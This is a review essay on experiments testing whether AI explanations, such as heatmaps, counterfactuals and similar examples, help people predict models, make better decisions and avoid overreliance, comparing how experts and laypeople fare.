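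Of the 240 people who completed the study, the researchers kept 192 whose written answers showed that they had understood the task. One group saw only a grid of 50 images sorted by how confident the network was in each class, and 80.8 percent of their answers were correct. A second group saw counterfactuals, rows of generated images in which an animal gradually turns from one class into the other. They were correct 84.5 percent of the time, which was not reliably better than the first group. The third group saw concept-based explanations, which highlight the parts of images that match recurring patterns in the network's activations. Only 32.2 percent of their answers were correct, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

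The third group's written comments help explain this failure. Many people expected the system to highlight a relevant feature completely and every time. One wrote that if the legs mattered, the system would have highlighted only the legs and spine, but it had highlighted the whole animal. Highlighting the whole animal also doesn't show whether colour or shape mattered, because both are in the same place. People without training learned less from these explanations, which came from inside the network, than from the plain grid of pictures.

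The counterfactuals had advantages that are not visible in the overall score. Everyone in that group identified the legs and 82 percent identified colour, compared with 86 and 59 percent of those who saw the plain grid. They did worse on the background, with 79 percent correct against 96, because the generated images also changed the background very slightly. Of the 21 people who reported noticing this, 12 concluded that the background mattered to the network. An expert who knows how such images are made might dismiss a faint change of tint as a by-product, but a layperson couldn't tell that from the picture alone.

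Some participants in all three groups also reasoned as if a rule could have no exceptions. They saw both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies, so they decided that colour was irrelevant, and most of them missed the colour bias. Those who thought in terms of likelihood did better, which suggests that the missing knowledge was partly about statistics rather than neural networks.

These networks are old by 2026 standards, and none of the experiments involved a large language model. But a more accurate network would not by itself solve the participants' problems. For example, a highlight over a whole animal would still not show whether the network was using the animal's colour or its shape.

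### When explanations helped

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online for experiments on three tasks. The usefulness of the explanations depended heavily on the task. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new ones. Most saw a heatmap with each of the five study images, made by one of six feature attribution methods. One group saw no heatmaps. Another saw maps of the parts of each image that tend to catch the eye, computed without the network, to check whether any colourful overlay makes people try harder.

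The first task used a network that had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues built. The network misclassified half the images, so being able to tell the animals apart didn't help participants predict its outputs. By the last round, people without heatmaps correctly predicted 63 percent of the outputs, and people who had studied GradCAM's heatmaps correctly predicted 84 percent. The maps made without the network gave no benefit, so the gain came from what GradCAM's heatmaps showed about the network.

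The second task was to predict how a network sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople could not easily tell apart by shape. Three of the six methods helped, but by less than on the first task. With SmoothGrad, which averages the saliency maps of many slightly altered copies of an image, people predicted the network's answer correctly 86 percent of the time in the last round, compared with 79 percent without heatmaps. On the third task, in which a network often confused red foxes with kit foxes, none of the six methods helped reliably.

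Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps failed to help with the foxes, where the highlighted regions looked similar in the two classes. A heatmap shows where to look. A reader can see the difference at once if the highlight falls on snow in one picture and grass in another, but if it falls on the ears of two foxes, she still does not know what about the ears matters. Faithfulness did not explain the failure. The fox heatmaps were no less faithful than the others by the standard deletion test, and on the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores. The visual complexity of the heatmaps did not explain it either. The similarity explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three tasks, which could differ in other ways too.

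It also fits the 2026 experiment by Baer and colleagues, whose heatmaps showed where the feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley. Participants had to discover for themselves that this difference mattered.

Explanations by example can avoid the problem because they let the reader compare whole images. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 native English speakers to judge whether a network had correctly read handwritten digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. There were 36 outputs, half of them wrong, and each was shown with three training images from the class the network had chosen. One group saw the images the network treated as most similar to the digit, and the other saw images chosen to be typical of the class.

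Typical examples made errors easier to spot. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw them rated the correctness of wrong outputs at 2.49, compared with 2.83 in the other group. Both groups rated correct outputs at about 4.3, so typical examples did not simply make people more suspicious. If a network misreads an untidy digit as a 4, its closest matches may be equally untidy 4s, which make the mistake look reasonable. The mismatch is easier to see next to three neat 4s. The study had no group without explanations, so it does not show whether seeing examples is better than seeing none.

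In the successful experiments, people could see and distinguish the feature that mattered without training once an explanation had pointed it out. These features included snow, leaf veins, the colour of a toy animal and the stroke of a digit. People also worked through many cases from the same model, so they could notice what stayed the same.

The loan applicant has neither advantage, because she receives only one letter, and "debt" on a form does not reveal the model's rule the way snow in a photograph can. Her letter is more like the highlighted fox ears, since it shows which part of her application mattered but not how the network used it.

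Even where heatmaps help, it is hard for a developer to know in advance which method to use, because one that worked on some images can easily do badly on others. Plain saliency maps, for example, were among the best methods for the leaves and among the worst for the huskies.

### What readers add to an explanation

People also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) measured this in 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79 percent of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Instead of neural networks, the study used logistic regression and decision trees, which are simple enough for the explanations to be exactly right, so that any false conclusion had to come from misreading an explanation.

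The models predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose level and body mass index. Participants saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall
- a map of how one person's result would change with two of the measurements
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, drawn as a tree or written as an equation

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave them enough information to tell whether one of the statements was true or false, but not the other.

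With the bar chart, for example, one open statement was that raising someone's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The correct answer was "cannot infer", as it was for every open statement. The bars show only how much the model relies on a measurement, not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. Many readers would still say yes, since both measurements are on the chart and both sound unhealthy.

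On the settled statements, 85 percent of people were right about the map, 68 percent about the bar chart, 53 percent about the counterfactual and 50 percent about the model itself. They did much worse on the open statements, where the right answer was "cannot infer". The best result was for the counterfactual, where only 39 percent answered correctly. Over the whole test, "cannot infer" was the right answer four times, but people chose it 1.9 times on average.

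Participants who overinterpreted the bar chart or the model itself were more confident in their answer than those who saw its limits. The other two formats showed no reliable difference in confidence. If this carries over to real decisions, a person's confidence would not be a reliable sign that she has understood an explanation's limits, and more confident people could even be more likely to read too much into it.

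Xuan and colleagues' data partly support their conclusion that the explanations people find easiest are also the most misleading. The map and the bar chart were the easiest to read, and people overinterpreted both more often than the counterfactual. But the model itself was hard to read, and people did not recognise its limits reliably more often than those of the map or the bar chart. Making an explanation harder to read would therefore be a poor way to prevent misreading.

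The results also suggest that counterfactuals can be harder to understand than their reputation for simplicity implies. Barely half the participants judged the settled statement correctly, and people rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than the bar chart. Participants often assumed, mistakenly, that the measurements mentioned in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Similarly, someone told only that she would have got the loan with 2,000 less debt may conclude that debt counted most against her, when her short job history, which was harder to change, might have counted more.

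A quiz may exaggerate the problem. Asking people to mark a statement "true, false or cannot infer" suggests an idea they might never have considered in daily life, and some will avoid "cannot infer" because it feels like giving up. Still, the statements the explanation left open were about which factors matter most and what would happen if they changed, and a refused applicant has good reason to wonder about both.

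People with more education did somewhat better on both kinds of statement. Baer et al. and Sixt et al. recruited only graduates, so their results may overstate how well the general public would do.

### What forward simulation can and cannot measure

Forward simulation has an advantage as a test of understanding because the correct answer is the model's actual output. Researchers do not need to know the true explanation or rely on people's opinion of their own understanding, and they can compare very different explanations on one scale. Baer and colleagues regard prediction as a minimal requirement, arguing that explanations that don't help people predict the model in a controlled task are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. That seems right for someone who supervises a model over many cases, but it is too strict for the loan applicant, who may only need to know what to change.

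Participants' prior knowledge can inflate their scores. Suppose a network labels everyday photographs correctly 95 percent of the time. Someone who just names what is in each picture will predict about 95 percent of its outputs without learning anything about the network. Colin and colleagues reduced this risk in the husky and fox tasks by using images that the network got wrong half the time, and Baer and colleagues reduced it by using meaningless lines. However, a set of images with 50 percent errors is unlike what people see in normal use, and meaningless lines prevent domain experts from using their knowledge.

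Explanations can also reveal the answer. If a heatmap always appeared on the left for class A and on the right for class B, anyone could predict the model's answer perfectly from the heatmap's position. Colin and colleagues therefore hid the heatmaps during the test. Baer and colleagues left them visible but made sure that their position was unrelated to the class. As a result, the first experiment measured whether participants could apply what they had learned to new images, while the second measured whether they could interpret a heatmap in front of them. Even the best participants in the second experiment probably couldn't have predicted the model's answers without the heatmap.

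This difference matters in practice because computing a feature attribution for a new case normally requires running the model on that case. Anyone who has the attribution can usually get the output too, so they do not need to predict it. A person who wants to know how the bank will treat her brother has to predict without a heatmap, as participants did in Colin and colleagues' experiment.

A high score can also be hard to interpret. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern. They may have learned to match the shape under the highlight to a letter without thinking of it as a rule, or they may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words. One written question cannot distinguish these possibilities, and the researchers suggest interviewing people or asking them to think aloud.

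Rare but important behaviour has almost no effect on prediction scores. In Sixt and colleagues' network, changing the position of an animal's legs altered the predicted class in 42 percent of cases, while changing its colour did so in only 7 percent. Someone who knew about the legs but not the colour would still predict most outputs correctly. If the two attributes were income and ethnicity instead, that person would miss the effect of ethnicity, which is what an auditor most needs to know about. For an audit, a better test is to ask people directly whether an attribute is relevant, as Sixt and colleagues did.

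Nobody can be expected to predict a chatbot's long answer word for word, so researchers can instead ask a language model questions with a few fixed answers. Some have used such questions to test the explanations that models write about themselves.

People can also know what a model does and still judge it poorly. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues asked participants whether a model was fit for use, but they dropped the question because participants approved models they knew were biased.

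## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

People who use an AI system usually want to make a decision, not predict the model's output. A loan officer has to judge whether an applicant will repay, whatever the bank's network predicts. Decision experiments therefore score people against the right answer to the case, so "fox" is the correct response to a picture of a fox even when the model labels it a dog.

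### The usual design

In the usual experiment, one group decides alone, a second group also sees the AI's answer, and a third sees the answer with an explanation. Comparing the third group with the first mixes the effect of the answer with the effect of the explanation. If the AI is right more often than the participants, they will improve by copying it, even if the explanation is meaningless. Only the comparison between the second and third groups isolates the effect of the explanation, because nothing else differs between them.

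*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) used this design for a task with two choices and real-world data. The AI's answers tended to help people, but the explanations added no specific benefit. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested the same people at all three stages. They were right 37.0 percent of the time alone, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose at the last stage, although their accuracy did not. The researchers had told them that the AI was historically right about 76 percent of the time, so many would probably have scored higher by accepting every answer.

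### The average across 27 articles

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 such studies from 27 articles. Haag compared AI with explanations to no help (about 4,589 participants) and to AI alone (7,706 participants). The analysis included only experiments with separate groups and yes-or-no decisions, and left out studies in which people predicted the model's output.

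To put different tasks on one scale, Haag divided each difference in accuracy by how much accuracy varied between people:

effect = (mean accuracy with explanations − mean accuracy without) / standard deviation

| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI and no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI and AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| … studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
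| … studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| … studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| … feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| … examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| … counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

If the standard deviation in a task is 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 is a gain of about 8 points and an effect of 0.09 is a gain of little more than 1 point. Most of the benefit of explained AI therefore seems to come from the AI's answer rather than its explanation.

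An average this small could hide large gains in some studies and large losses in others. Haag measured this heterogeneity as the share of the variation between results that chance differences between samples don't explain. For explained AI compared with no help, it was 86 percent, so 0.52 is a poor guide to any particular task. For explained AI compared with AI alone, it was 50 percent, but it fell to 15 percent when Haag removed 5 of the 68 estimates, while the average effect hardly changed. Apart from a few unusual results, the studies mostly found that explanations add little.

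Even the small gain may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning flaws that could distort its result, such as failing to report how people were assigned to groups or dropping more than a tenth of them from the analysis. Of the 33 studies, 17 had a low risk, 12 raised some concerns and 4 had a high risk. The worse the rating, the more explanations appeared to add to the AI's answer. Without the high-risk studies the effect is 0.07, and the interval includes zero. (Haag reports the effect in the "some concerns" group as significant, which doesn't fit an interval that also includes zero.)

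The type of explanation made no significant difference, but the types may still differ in how well they work, because the interval for counterfactuals includes both modest harm and modest benefit. Haag suggests, plausibly, that the fit between an explanation and its task matters more than its type, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

An earlier meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found that explained AI improved performance overall, but explanations had no effect beyond that of the AI's answer. According to Haag, that analysis covered nine articles, and its estimate for explanations was similarly small. The change from "no effect" in 2022 to "a small effect" in 2026 therefore probably reflects the larger sample more than better explanations.

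### Accepting wrong answers

Explanations can change people's behaviour without changing how accurate their decisions are. Imagine that an AI is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, a person accepts 56 of its right answers and 12 of its wrong ones. She rejects the other 18 wrong answers, so she decides correctly 74 times. With explanations, she accepts 63 right answers and 19 wrong ones, and again decides correctly 74 times. The explanations have made her more willing to agree with the AI in general, so she gains seven correct decisions and loses seven.

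Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. It matters most where a person is supposed to catch the system's errors, because she now accepts 19 wrong answers instead of 12.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier experiments in which people and the AI were about equally good at a task. Explanations appeared to make people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than if they had worked without it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found something similar with explanations written by a language model. People relied on the AI more when they saw explanations, largely because they accepted more wrong predictions, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The breakdown by right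 and wrong predictions comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that overreliance on AI arises because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. Another account is that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust. In some earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For instance, to check an AI's explanation of its answer to a reading comprehension question, a person has to read the passage, so she may as well answer the question herself or simply trust the AI.

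In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance, which is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. On harder mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to check and when a correct answer paid more.

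This is good evidence that overreliance is not inevitable, but mazes are unusually well suited to explanations. Solving a large maze is slow, while people can quickly check whether a proposed route hits a wall, without knowing anything about AI. A loan officer cannot check a SHAP chart this way, because it doesn't establish whether the applicant will repay.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into those that help people understand the system and those that make them consider the evidence for themselves, such as making them wait before they see the AI's advice. In one experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, remedies of the second kind reduced overreliance, but people also accepted fewer of the AI's correct answers. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

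*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Explanations in ordinary language raised the odds of a correct decision by 16 percent. Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined piece of advice and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice down. The researchers found no measurable drop in how often people overrode wrong advice. However, the confidence interval for the increase in odds runs from zero to 33 percent, so the result is consistent with the small benefit Haag describes.

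### Whether people read the explanation

People can't use an explanation to catch an error if they don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. The analysis covers 283 participants, who decided alone, saw the AI's suggestion, and then decided again. Most also saw an explanation in the form of highlighting, a bar chart or text. The suggestions came from either a set of prepared answers or a simple model, both right in 73 percent of cases.

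The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one explanation, and 87 percent of the people who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction. They had little reason to read closely, because the case was the easiest in the set and the AI's suggestion matched everyone's first choice. But in 45 percent of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. They took about half as long when the suggestion matched their choice as when it differed.

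Their accuracy still rose from 65.5 to 72.3 percent, almost exactly the AI's level. People who made their final decision in under two seconds were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those who took more than 20, though harder cases probably took longer. Skimming was therefore a reasonable way to score well on this task, but people who skimmed would be unlikely to notice if the AI was treating some group of students unfairly.

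### A loan study with four kinds of explanation

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared explanations for decisions like the loan officer's. The 288 participants, most with little experience of lending, approved or rejected eight loan applications after eight practice cases with feedback. The AI was a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) rather than a neural network. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction, and its general accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation: similar applicants, a SHAP chart, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals.

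The researchers had expected the SHAP chart to produce the highest accuracy, but it made no significant difference. The counterfactuals came closer, but their p-value of 0.015 was above the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance. The baseline group had no AI, so even a clear gain could have come from having the AI rather than from the explanation.

Cau and Spano nevertheless conclude that counterfactuals improved accuracy, based on an analysis they ran after seeing these results. They report that counterfactuals made people accept more of the AI's correct predictions, but also a trend towards lower accuracy when the AI was correct. These cannot both be true, because in a yes-or-no decision, accepting a correct prediction is the same as deciding correctly. The numbers seem more consistent with counterfactuals mainly helping people reject the AI's wrong predictions. But only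 three of the eight loans had a wrong prediction, so the evidence for this is very limited.

People rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the SHAP chart. Those who saw counterfactuals also gave lower ratings to the AI's prediction and confidence than people who saw the same information without an explanation. If counterfactuals did improve decisions, then performance went up while perceived understanding went down. At the least, this is a reason not to choose between explanations by asking people which one they find clearest.

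The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation. The odds that people agreed with the AI were more than three times as high when its confidence was high. A single number that people know how to read can apparently influence them more than a chart of eleven attributes, but this is useful only if the AI's confidence tracks how often it is right.

### Explanations that look wrong

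An explanation can also make people trust a system too little. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students the outputs of a simulated cat-and-dog classifier. One group saw no explanations, another saw highlights on features such as ears, eyes and paws, and a third saw them on the background or a nondescript patch of fur. The researchers drew the highlights by hand and fixed the classifier's accuracy at either 95 or 70 percent. After viewing 40 images, the students predicted whether the classifier would be right on each of 50 new ones, then estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

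Students who saw the meaningless highlights underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though it got as many images right for them as for the other students. Students who saw the meaningful highlights did not give higher estimates than those who saw no explanations. With about ten students for each combination of explanation and accuracy, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest increase.

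Nourani and colleagues point out that a highlight may make no sense to people and still show correctly what a model used. The low estimates of accuracy were wrong here because the new images came from the same collection as the old ones, but they would be sensible if the classifier were going to be used on different kinds of photographs. Someone who learns that a model recognises wolves by the snow has good reason to expect errors on summer photographs, however accurate the model has been so far. If developers offered only explanations that look reasonable, users would not get this warning.

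### Whether the explanation contained anything new

The average effect could be small because people ignore or misread explanations, or because the explanations contain nothing useful for the decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to distinguish between these possibilities.

They start with an ideal reasoner who knows how everything in a case relates to the right answer. A program computes an explanation from the case and the AI's answer, so the explanation holds nothing that this reasoner could not already work out from them. Its value to the reasoner is exactly zero. Explanations can help real people only because people miss things that are in front of them. How much room that leaves is

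room for improvement = R(case) − R(human decisions)

R(case) is the ideal reasoner's average score when it sees the full case. R(human decisions) is its score when it sees only the decisions people made without the explanation.

Suppose 60 of 100 borrowers will repay. Someone who approves everyone is right 60 times, and the ideal reasoner with all the application forms is right 80 times. If it saw only an experienced officer's decisions, it would be right 78 times, so an explanation could add at most 2 correct decisions. If it saw only a beginner's decisions, it would be right 64 times, so an explanation could add up to 16. The same explanation could therefore help the beginner much more than the officer, even if both understood it perfectly.

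Guo and colleagues applied this method to two older experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. They did poorly, and their own decisions captured only about a fifth of the value available in the text. Similar reviews and LIME heatmaps both contained information that people had not used. Accuracy rose by 8 percentage points with the similar reviews and by 10 with the heatmaps.

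In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. Most readers can tell this without help, and the explanations added almost no relevant information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. The effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1, even with explanations written by experts. This null result is only weak evidence that people misunderstood the explanations, because even people who understood them had little to gain.

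Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted the second result. They already knew that result, so forecasting the results of new experiments would be a stronger test. Also, even when people could make better decisions, they may not do so.

In the first experiment, one group saw heatmaps that highlighted words at random, and its accuracy still rose by 7 points. The confidence interval, from 3 to 10, overlaps with that of the LIME heatmaps, from 7 to 13. Random highlights contain no information about the model, but they may have made people read more carefully. Whatever caused this improvement may also explain much of the benefit of the LIME heatmaps. But in the husky and wolf experiment by Colin and colleagues, people who studied heatmaps made without the network got no better at predicting its outputs.

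### Deciding well without understanding the model

The random heatmaps improved people's decisions without teaching them anything about how the model worked. People can also decide better by copying an AI that outperforms them, or by checking a route through a maze. Higher accuracy in these experiments is therefore not evidence that someone understands the model.

People can also predict a network's outputs well without making better decisions. Someone who has learned that a network tells wolves from huskies by the snow may predict its outputs very well, but if she cannot tell the two animals apart herself, she still won't know whether a given animal is a wolf. She knows when to distrust the network, but in a yes-or-no test that helps her only if distrust points to the right answer. Spillner and colleagues cite 2020 research by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that neither people's performance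 on substitute tasks nor their opinions of a system predicted how well they did on the actual decision task.

Participants in decision experiments also take the role of the loan officer, not the applicant. An explanation that doesn't make the officer more accurate could still help an applicant spot a wrong figure or contest a refusal.

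## Comparisons of experts and non-experts

A person can be an expert in the subject an AI system makes decisions about, in how AI works, in both or in neither. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) studied users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings, partly because they vary so much in both kinds of knowledge. For example, a lifelong birdwatcher may recognise a wrong answer at once without knowing what a neural network is.

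Researchers usually study one audience at a time. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies from 2019 to 2024 that tested explanations on users. Of these, 29 focused on domain experts such as radiologists and fraud analysts, 33 focused on general users, and only 17 included both technical and non-technical people.

### Knowledge of the domain

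Radiologists differ from online workers in age, education and motivation as well as medical knowledge, so a gap between the two groups is hard to attribute to expertise. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, avoided this problem by testing the same people in a domain they knew and one they did not. Their 96 participants, all native English speakers, judged whether a network had correctly read handwritten digits. Half the digits were the familiar ones, and half were in Kannada, the Indian script they used again in their 2025 experiment.

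The network was about 96 percent accurate in both scripts, but the researchers selected 42 outputs, 18 of which were wrong. Each output came with the three training images that the network treated as most similar. Participants saw a standard image of every digit before they started. They rated how much they agreed that each output was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
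|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs that people accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs that people rejected | 77% | 43% |
| Mean rating of wrong outputs | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Mean time spent on a wrong output | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

(The percentages seem to leave out neutral ratings.)

Lack of domain knowledge made little difference when the network was right, but people missed many more of the network's errors on the unfamiliar Kannada digits than on familiar digits. They spent as long on the errors in both cases, so they do not seem to have rushed the Kannada digits. They also reported no less trust in the system after seeing the Kannada digits.

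The likely reason is that readers of a script know how much a digit can vary. Anyone who grew up with our numerals knows that a 2 may have a loop at the bottom, and that a closed loop at the top makes it something else. A newcomer to Kannada can't tell from three similar digits which differences matter.

Ford and Keane's experiment can't support their conclusion that the examples did not help people spot mistakes in Kannada, because every participant saw examples. An earlier experiment by the same research group, published in 2021, included people who saw no explanations, but it used only familiar digits. People who saw similar examples still recognised the network's mistakes as mistakes, but judged them less harshly than people who saw no explanations. So examples can make a wrong answer look more reasonable even to people who can read the digit.

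Domain knowledge also partly protects people from wrong explanations. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues (2024) in which people identified birds with help from an AI, and some of its explanations were designed to contradict the picture. Wrong explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. In a related experiment on architectural styles, wrong written explanations also left people worse at the task when they later worked without the AI, perhaps because they had taken the explanations as lessons in the subject.

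#### Journalists and online workers

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of professionals with laypeople in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*. They asked 406 online workers and 27 journalists to judge how truthful eight news items were, before and after seeing a rating from a simulated AI. The AI was right about six items and wrong about two. One group saw only the AI's rating, a second also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw the rating and a short written explanation. People prepared all the explanations as an ideal version of what a future system might offer.

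The online workers were right 73 percent of the time alone and 82 percent with the AI, which was better than the AI alone at 75 percent. The journalists were right 88 percent of the time alone and 89 percent with the AI. Schmitt and colleagues report that written explanations improved the online workers' performance and brought it close to the journalists'.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The gap between online workers and journalists was not statistically significant with written explanations (p = 0.32), but it was not significant without them either (p = 0.06). Only eight to ten journalists used each version, so the tests could easily have missed a real gap. A more direct and better test of whether explanations help online workers would compare those who had written explanations with those who saw only the rating.

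If the written explanations did help, it may be because they could include facts from outside sources that the article did not mention. A journalist might already know these facts or know how to look them up. The explanations gave laypeople some of the knowledge that experts bring to the task, but they taught laypeople about the news story rather than about how the AI worked.

Both groups agreed with the AI less often when it was wrong than when it was right, but the journalists were much better at resisting its mistakes than the lay online workers. According to Schmitt and colleagues, the version with written explanations also led people, especially the online workers, to accept wrong ratings.

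It isn't clear which part of the journalists' expertise protected them. The researchers gave all participants a questionnaire about their media literacy, including how they evaluate sources. Online workers with high scores were no better at judging the news on their own than those with low scores, and journalists did better than online workers with similar scores. Professional practice apparently involves more than the habits people report in a questionnaire.

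#### Doctors

Explanations may add little for specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a saliency map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction and to 88.5 percent with the map added, but the second increase was not significant.

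Medical training also does not guarantee that clinicians will resist a bad model. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that explanations shown on medical images did not protect clinicians from biased models. A doctor who can diagnose the patient independently can notice the model's error, but to avoid following it she must still give her own judgement more weight than the model's output.

Experts and non-experts also adjust their trust differently. Ford and Keane cite a 2020 experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan, in which domain experts trusted a system more if they saw its correct answers first than if they saw its errors first. The order made no difference to novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy even after seeing several mistakes. The order shouldn't have affected the experts either, but they at least responded to the errors. Novices may not have recognised how serious the errors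 were.

### Knowledge of machine learning

Training in machine learning might make people more critical of explanations. In 2021 Ehsan and colleagues tested how such training affects people's impressions of them by comparing 96 students on a university AI course with 53 online workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI.

Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. All three robots made the same moves, which a small learning program had chosen by scoring each possible move and taking the highest. The program used a table of scores rather than a neural network. The robots differed only in their commentary. The first gave reasons in everyday language, the second only announced each move ("I will move right"), and the third gave the raw scores without labels. Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including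 intelligence and how understandable their explanations were, and wrote down why.

Across all the qualities combined, AI students and online workers both preferred the robot that gave reasons, but they disagreed about the other two. The odds of ranking the raw scores higher were about twice as great for AI students as for online workers, and the reverse was true for the plain announcements.

The AI students found the announcements easier to understand than the scores, but they ranked the robot with the scores as more intelligent. Many wrote that the scores were evidence of an algorithm, or that they could use the scores to fix the robot if it failed. A few worked out that the robot always took the move with the highest score, but the scores contained no information about why one move was better than another.

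Some online workers were impressed by the numbers because they could not understand them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Both groups trusted the numbers too much, but the students did so because they expected to be able to use them.

Their training did help in one respect. The students pointed out that a simple program can print "I am going up" whenever a robot goes up, so the announcement is no sign of intelligence. The online workers had no clear view about which robot was the most intelligent, possibly because they didn't know how easily a program can produce such a sentence.

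Both groups most liked the commentary from a translation model, which generated reasons a person might have given for the robot's moves instead of reporting the robot's calculation. Neither group could check whether those reasons matched the scores. The experiment measured only impressions, so it cannot show which group understood the robots better. Students also differ from online workers in more than their knowledge of AI.

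Working professionals can also trust explanations too much. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues of data scientists and machine-learning engineers who used explanation tools. The participants took the tools' charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. Like the data scientists who picked a favourite method when two explanations disagreed, they had the training to investigate further but did not use it.

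A small study from 2026 found experts somewhat harder to please. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, observed ten novices and ten machine-learning experts using DashAI, a free program for building models without writing code. The models worked on data in tables. Participants produced and interpreted three kinds of explanation:

- a graph of how the model's prediction changes with one feature
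- a ranking of features by how much the model's performance drops when their values are shuffled
- a SHAP chart for a single case

At least 16 of the 20 people completed each task. Novices mostly agreed that the explanations were useful, accurate and trustworthy, while experts were more critical of the explanations' detail and completeness. With so few people, the difference in overall ratings could be due to chance (p = 0.082).

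If the difference is real, the novices' approval does not necessarily mean that the explanations suited them better. People who don't know what a SHAP chart leaves out have no reason to call it incomplete. Abarca and colleagues did not test whether either group could predict the models' outputs. They say that the explanations increased people's confidence in the system, but everyone had explanations, so there was no baseline without them.

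### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand something until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who introduced the term in 2002, asked people to rate how well they understood devices and natural phenomena. After trying to explain them, people lowered their ratings. Later researchers found the same with bicycles, voting and mental disorders. The illusion is weaker for facts, such as the names of capitals, and for procedures, such as baking, perhaps because people can more easily tell whether they know them.

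One cause seems to be that people mistake knowing the parts for knowing how they work together. Someone who can name a bicycle's pedals, chain and wheels feels that she understands it. But she may not be able to draw how the chain connects the pedals to the back wheel, and few people ask her to in everyday life.

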